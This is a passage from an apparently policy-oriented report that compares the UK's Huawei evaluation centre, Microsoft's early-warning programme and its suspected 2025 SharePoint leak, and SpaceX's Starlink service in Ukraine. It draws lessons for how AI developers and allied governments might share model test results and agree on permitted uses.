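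In 2019 the board reported further serious problems in Huawei's engineering but did not blame them on interference by the Chinese state, according to Li and Soo in the South China Morning Post. Sloppy code and a deliberate back door call for different remedies, but sloppy code is still dangerous because anyone who finds a flaw can exploit it.

Huawei promised to reform its software engineering, but the UK's Huawei oversight board said in its 2020 report that it had seen nothing to give it confidence that the company could complete the reforms. The board wanted sustained evidence of better work. The report also discussed a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, according to Converge Digest.

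Over the decade, the board could say that the centre was competent and that particular flaws existed and seemed to come from poor engineering, but it could not promise that the centre had found every flaw or that Huawei's next update would be safe.

#### Why testing did not settle the question

The British government also had to decide whether to depend on Huawei when the Chinese government might one day compel the company to help it, a question that examining source code cannot answer. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2020 Annual Report* (2020) notes that the board had no direct authority over Huawei's wider strategy or its interests outside Britain.

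In January 2020 the British government kept Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of the country's 5G networks and limited its share of the rest. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around other components, which would be much harder to assess. In July ministers banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

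American pressure over several years had also made it harder for Britain to keep Huawei, so the technical advice was probably not the only reason for Britain's reversal. Australia had effectively excluded Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018 without running a centre like Britain's. The two allies could reach different decisions about the same company because they disagreed about how much future risk to accept.

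#### Testers and ministers

The centre is a good model for AI because its examination is continuous and its staff have deep access and publish an overall verdict each year. AISI publishes results for individual models but doesn't give ministers a regular public opinion on each developer. The board's phrase "limited assurance" was useful because ministers could tell from it that the checks were working and the result was still unsatisfactory.

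Examining only one supplier is also risky. Britain had no equivalent centres for Ericsson and Nokia, Huawei's main European rivals. If AISI finds 20 faults in one developer's model and has never examined a competitor's, officials can't conclude that the competitor's model is safer. A developer might also decide to withhold its models from testers rather than appear in an unflattering report.

Britain had more influence over Huawei than it has over American AI developers. Huawei had a strong reason to pay for a centre in Oxfordshire, because it wanted to show other customers that a cautious Western government accepted its equipment. OpenAI and Anthropic don't need British approval nearly as much. Britain could also buy instead from Ericsson and Nokia, which were based in friendly countries and made competitive products.

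Engineers can read source code line by line, but nobody can work out everything a model will do by reading its weights. A developer can also change a hosted model overnight, whereas an operator usually decides when to install an update on its own equipment. An AI version of the centre would therefore need to keep testing the live service and be told of changes. Ministers would still have to judge how far to depend on a company that must obey another government.

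### Early notice of software flaws

When Microsoft software has a flaw, security firms can block attacks that use it, which protects customers who haven't yet installed the update, or patch, that fixes it. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives selected firms details of the flaw shortly before release so that their protection is ready when the patch comes out. Red Hot Cyber (2025), an Italian security news site, reports that MAPP has about 100 partners and gives them up to five days' notice.

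The notice can include proof-of-concept code, which shows how to exploit the flaw. A defender can use it to test a new filter, but an attacker could adapt it within hours. Partners therefore sign contracts forbidding them from taking part in attacks. In 2012 Microsoft removed the Chinese firm Hangzhou DPtech for disclosing such code without permission.

#### The suspected leak of 2025

In July 2025 attackers broke into organisations that ran their own copies of SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Red Hot Cyber reports that they compromised more than 400 systems, including some belonging to government agencies.

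The dates made people suspect a leak. A researcher demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May. Microsoft told MAPP partners about it on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to a Trend Micro executive in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Microsoft dates the first known attacks to 7 July as well, one day before it released its first patch, which did not fully fix the flaw.

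The timing fits a leak from a partner, but it doesn't prove one. The attackers could have found the flaw themselves, learned of it from someone connected with the contest, or stolen the details from a partner that had done nothing wrong. The attacks began before Microsoft's patch, so the attackers can't have learned of the flaw by studying the patch.

Microsoft restricted the programme anyway. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025), the change took effect in July and applies to partners in countries, including China, where firms must report flaws to their governments. Windows Central reports that the programme's dozen or so Chinese members now get a general written description when the patch comes out, instead of proof-of-concept code beforehand.

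*Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, overstates the change in its title, since the Chinese firms still receive some information. The brief's stronger point is that this was not the first such incident. Microsoft had relied on contracts for years after it removed DPtech, although a contract is of little use when the law requires a partner to hand over the information.

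#### How many recipients, and how much detail

The number of recipients has a large effect on the risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that each partner has a 1% chance of leaking a particular notice, independently of the others. With 100 partners, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With five partners, the chance of a leak is about 5%. In practice partners differ, and one careless or compromised firm can pose more risk than dozens of careful ones combined. But a developer that sends 30 governments a full account of an unreleased model's abilities should expect the account to leak eventually.

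Microsoft responded by giving some recipients less detail, and giving it later. An AI developer could similarly send full test results only to a few institutes. It could also define the restricted group as Microsoft did, by the legal duty to report flaws, which a country could change, rather than by nationality. Before it briefs an ally, a developer should ask whether that country's law could force the recipient to pass the information to an intelligence service, a regulator or a member of the public who files a request for it.

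Even an allied country's intelligence agency may want to use a flaw before anyone repairs it. Officials briefed for defensive purposes could promise in writing not to pass the information to colleagues who conduct attacks, but the company would struggle to check that they had kept the promise.

Information about software flaws is easier to share safely than information about dangerous capabilities. Once customers install the patch, a leaked notice loses most of its value to attackers. The weakness in Australia's Medicare portal was a problem of this kind. No single patch can fix a model's ability to design new attacks, and leaked advice on getting the model to design them could remain useful for months, especially if a similar open-weight model appears. Microsoft also knows what its partners need to do with a notice, while an AI developer may be warning a government about a danger that nobody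 yet knows how to fix.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, owned by the American company SpaceX, provides internet access through thousands of satellites in low orbit. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, a Ukrainian minister publicly asked Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, for help. Musk replied within hours that the service was active and more terminals were on their way. Ukrainian hospitals, officials and soldiers were soon using it, and it became essential for communicating and directing drones at the front.

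The arrangement's great strength was speed, since a normal military purchase would have taken months. But nobody had settled who would pay in the long run, which military uses SpaceX would allow, or who would decide where the service worked. In September 2022 SpaceX told the Pentagon it could not fund the service indefinitely. Musk said publicly in October that the company would keep paying, but by then Ukraine's army depended on an offer he could have withdrawn.

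#### What is established and what is disputed

SpaceX did limit some uses of the service. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones. She argued that SpaceX had never meant Starlink to be a weapon.

Both sides also agree that Musk did not provide Starlink coverage near Crimea in 2022, when Ukraine wanted to use it to guide sea drones towards Russian warships. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) initially said that Musk had told engineers to switch off existing coverage. After Musk objected, Isaacson corrected this, saying that coverage there had never been on and that Musk had refused a request to extend it.

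The correction changes how to judge the episode, because switching off a service during an attack would break an arrangement soldiers were relying on, while declining to extend it would not. But the effect was much the same for the Ukrainians operating the drones, who apparently did not know where the coverage ended.

Musk said he had feared a major escalation of the war. He also said American sanctions on Crimea prevented SpaceX from providing service there without government approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president to turn it on. His account leaves it unclear how far he was following the law and how far he was acting on his own judgement about the war.

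In a separate allegation, Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had told an engineer to cut working coverage in areas that included part of the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in late September 2022. Staff reportedly deactivated at least 100 terminals, and Ukrainian troops lost contact with one another. SpaceX disputed the report. The allegation deserves serious attention because three people familiar with the order described it to Reuters, but they were unnamed and no document confirming the order is public.

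#### What the contracts changed

The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it was buying Starlink services for Ukraine, but kept the terms secret for security reasons. Isaacson writes that SpaceX also began selling a military version, Starshield, and let the US government decide how to use it in Ukraine and elsewhere. Poland pays for many of the ordinary terminals.

These contracts gave SpaceX a paying customer and reduced its reasons for leaving. They also moved some difficult military decisions from a businessman to a government that answers to American voters. In February 2025 Reuters reported that US negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine to sign an agreement on minerals. Musk denied it. Ukraine had reason to take the possibility seriously either way, because the Pentagon was the customer and Ukraine could not enforce the contract.

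A contract also can't prevent a technical failure. On 24 July 2025, a software fault interrupted Starlink service worldwide for about two and a half hours, including for Ukrainian forces along the front.

#### Terms to settle before a war

An ally that wants to use a frontier model in its defence should agree with the developer on the permitted uses before it depends on the model. A cyber agency might assume that tracing an intruder through a foreign server counts as defence, while the developer regards it as an attack. If they discover the disagreement during an emergency, the developer may block urgent work. The agency and the developer could go through a few dozen realistic tasks beforehand and record which ones the developer allows, which it forbids and whom to ask about the rest.

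An ally should also be a party to any contract its safety depends on. If the US government buys a service for an ally, the agreement could give the ally its own right to notice and an explanation. This would prevent the supplier and the Pentagon from changing the terms without telling the ally, though it would not stop an American order.

AI is easier to replace than Starlink in one important respect. Ukraine could run an open-weight model in a government building as a fallback, which it can't do with a satellite network.

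A weakened AI model can also be harder to notice than a lost satellite connection. Soldiers know at once when a terminal stops working. If a developer quietly restricts a model's security work, the model may still respond to every request but find fewer flaws. An agency can detect this by giving the model the same test problems every week and comparing the results.

### The five cases compared

The table separates the power to cut off information or service from the ability to check it, because different people often held them.

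| Case | Who held the information | Who could verify it | Who could cut it off | What repaired trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear secrets | The US government, with part of the knowledge in Britain | British scientists, within the limits of their own programme | Congress, by law | Britain's own weapons, a shared Soviet threat and the 1958 change in the law |
| Banking | The bank, with each supervisor seeing only part of it | Auditors and supervisors, if they could examine the whole group | The bank, or a country whose secrecy law blocked sharing | The 1992 standards repaired it partly, by letting hosts refuse poorly supervised banks |
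| Huawei's equipment | Huawei | The evaluation centre, under the Oversight Board | Huawei, though Britain could stop buying its equipment | Nothing did, and Britain ordered operators to remove Huawei from 5G networks |
| Software flaws | Microsoft | Security firms, by testing the flaw themselves | Microsoft | Microsoft reduced the risk with later and less detailed notices for some firms, but suspicion remained |
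| Starlink | SpaceX | Ukrainian users could see a loss of service but not the reason for it | SpaceX or the US government | Paid contracts repaired it partly, while leaving Ukraine dependent on Washington |
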